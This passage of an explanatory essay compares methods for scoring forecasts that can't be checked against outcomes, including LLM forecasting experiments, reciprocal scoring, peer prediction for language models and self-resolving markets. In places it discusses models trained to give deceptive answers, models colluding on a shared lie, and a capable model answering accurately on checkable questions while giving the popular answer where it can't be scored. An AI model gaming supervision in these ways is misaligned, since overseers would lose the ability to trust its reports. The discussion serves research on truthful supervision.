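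The researchers gave 24 language models a written report on each game and asked for probabilities. For the conditional questions, they then revealed a later event from the game and asked again. When the new fact should have moved a probability by more than five points, the models moved it in the right direction 86–94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so badly that, on average, their new forecasts were no closer to the truth than the old ones.

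| Forecast after the new fact | Average squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the language models | 0.119 | 34 points |
| How often such events happened in other games | 0.064 | 25 points |
| True chance before the new fact | 0.015 | 12 points |

The last row shows how little the new facts usually changed. A forecaster who knew the original probabilities and ignored the new facts would have easily beaten every model, so most of the models' error came from misjudging the game itself. They had also done badly on the ordinary questions, where none beat the average from other games. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about conditional reasoning than it was designed to be. Lee and colleagues also ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings where they could, which probably made them look worse than they are.

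For causal questions, the researchers used a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people. They asked models how many people would catch the disease by day 40 or day 60, then asked again assuming that 25%, 50% or 90% of people received a vaccine on day 21. They ran the same epidemic 1,000 times under each condition. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. Their average error was 0.70 on the study's scale, compared with 2.86 for that forecast.

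Language models can evidently work out what a vaccine does in a textbook epidemic. This is weaker evidence that they can judge the effect of a mask rule in a real country, where the forecaster isn't given the infection rate. Even without the vaccine, only 7 of the 24 models beat standard epidemic equations that used only the figures in the report.

One result does connect the simulations with the real world, because the models set their upper estimates too low in both. Lee and colleagues asked the models for a number that the outcome should exceed only 25% of the time. Outcomes exceeded it 56% of the time in Freeciv, at 150 turns ahead, and 82% of the time in historical records of measles in American states, at 20 weeks ahead.

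The researchers suggest training models on such simulations, which could provide labels for any number of conditional and causal questions. Nobody has yet tested whether the skill would carry over to real events. As with the shopping adviser's simulated purchases, a model trained on a simulated epidemic can learn only about the world the programmers built.

### Paying forecasters to agree

When a developer has neither an outcome nor a simulation to check answers against, they can still compare answers with each other. Christiano mentioned a version of this in which two models that can't communicate have to give matching accounts. The truth might be the easiest account for both to settle on, but he thought the scheme was unlikely to work.

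Karger and colleagues propose applying the idea to people through reciprocal scoring, which splits skilled forecasters into two groups and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to research the question carefully, the best way to predict their answer is to research it carefully too.

They tested this on ten questions that did have answers, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases on June 30, 2021. The 1,284 participants were randomly assigned to three groups, and the prizes in each group went to different people. The error scale is relative, and lower is better:

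| Who could win a prize | Median error |
|---|---|
| Those closest to the outcome | −0.53 |
| Those closest to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Anyone, by lottery | −0.34 |

So predicting the panel worked about as well as predicting the outcome. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, scoring by outcomes did slightly better. But participants could expect the superforecasters to be nearly right on these questions. The researchers then used the method for its intended purpose, asking two teams of about a dozen forecasters how various policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Nobody can score those answers in the same way.

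Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can agree without being right. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they all give the same number for pandemic deaths over the next century. They would win by all saying 0, just as they would if they had done serious research and all said 500 million. The researchers propose including someone whom everyone knows to be conscientious. If Anna always does the research, Bob and Charlie can win only by doing it too.

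This deals with laziness but not with a shared mistake. In the merger example, the true chance was 30% and the judges believed 80%. A forecaster who knows the truth but expects the other group to say 80% would lose 0.25 by saying 30% and nothing by saying 80%. For the same reason, a forecaster gains nothing by using information that no one else has. The researchers recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. They also recommend forecasters with good records, who will expect accuracy from each other. But those records come from questions that resolved, so this again assumes that accuracy on those questions transfers to questions that don't resolve.

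### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Peer prediction is a subtler method, which rewards an answer for being informative about someone else's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. One model gives an answer, and another, the "expert", uses it to predict what a third model will answer. The score is

log(chance of the third model's answer, given the first answer) − log(chance without it)

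Suppose two models, A and B, study the evidence on many policies and say whether each one saved lives. Before hearing from A, the expert gives B a 50% chance of saying "yes". If the two models are honest, they agree 80% of the time, so the expert raises that chance to 80% when A says "yes" and lowers it to 20% when A says "no". A's score, calculated with natural logarithms, rises by 0.47 when B agrees and falls by 0.92 when B disagrees.

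| What A does | A's average score |
|---|---|
| Reports its conclusion | 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19 |
| Gives an answer that says nothing | 0 |
| Reports the opposite | 0.2 × 0.47 − 0.8 × 0.92 = −0.64 |

Honesty pays best here, and nobody needed to know which policies had worked. But suppose both models could instead repeat what the newspapers said about each policy, and would then agree 95% of the time. Once the expert had learned this, A's average score would be

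0.95 × log(0.95 / 0.5) + 0.05 × log(0.05 / 0.5) = 0.49

That is more than twice the score for studying the evidence. The score would be the same even if the newspapers were wrong about every policy, so the target is agreement again.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants start from the same assumptions, honest reporting is stable and no other stable arrangement gives a higher reward. They prove a similar but weaker result for large, varied groups. In these proofs, each model has only one answer of its own, and honesty means reporting that answer, even if it is false. The proofs therefore don't cover a model that can choose between an answer based on the evidence and one based on the newspapers.

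Their experiment is still encouraging. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, and it regained most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, yet this method worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly, probably because a persuasive answer can fool a judge more easily than it can help predict other models' answers.

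However, the answers came from four copies of the same model, and only one was instructed to deceive. Because most copies were honest, an answer that predicted the others was usually true. If most had told the same lie, it might have scored higher than the truth. The researchers call collusion a challenging problem that needs more work. Language models trained on similar text could also share a mistake without colluding. The test questions came from school and academic benchmarks because the researchers needed the correct answers to measure the improvement.

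### A market settled by its last forecaster

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) uses a better-informed forecaster's prediction in place of the outcome. People give their probabilities one after another, seeing all the earlier ones. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing, so with a 5% chance it lasts for 20 forecasts on average. The last forecast then serves as the answer, and earlier forecasters earn money according to how much closer they moved the market to that answer. The final few get a flat fee, because too few forecasts follow theirs for the last forecaster to have learned much that they didn't know.

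The last forecaster has seen everyone else's contribution, so the final probability should be a reasonable stand-in for the truth. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody moves the market or earns anything, so Anna, Bob and Charlie can no longer earn a reward by all saying 0. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is stable under assumptions close to those for ordinary prediction markets. Participants must be fully rational and share the same starting beliefs, and their evidence must be independent given the truth.

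Independent evidence is hard to get on the questions that need this method. If everyone forecasting a mask rule's effect has read the same flawed study, the flaw affects all their evidence, and the last forecaster absorbs it from the others' conclusions too. In an ordinary market, the outcome would eventually expose the mistake.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical of simply paying traders in an ordinary market according to its own final price.

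A market that settles at its own final prices is a bubble, because the shares have no value apart from what other traders will pay. Researchers once ran a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, and settled it at its final prices when the replications took too long. Its forecasts were right 75% of the time, but the traders had believed that real results would decide their winnings, so their success is no evidence that the method works when people know there will be no results.

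A developer could hide some questions that will resolve among those that won't, so that a group that agreed on a mistake would risk losing points. This works only if the answerer can't tell the two kinds apart, and a capable model usually could. For example, official statistics will show how many people died of a disease by June, but never how many would have died without a mask rule. The model could forecast the official figure accurately and give the popular answer about masks without losing points on either.
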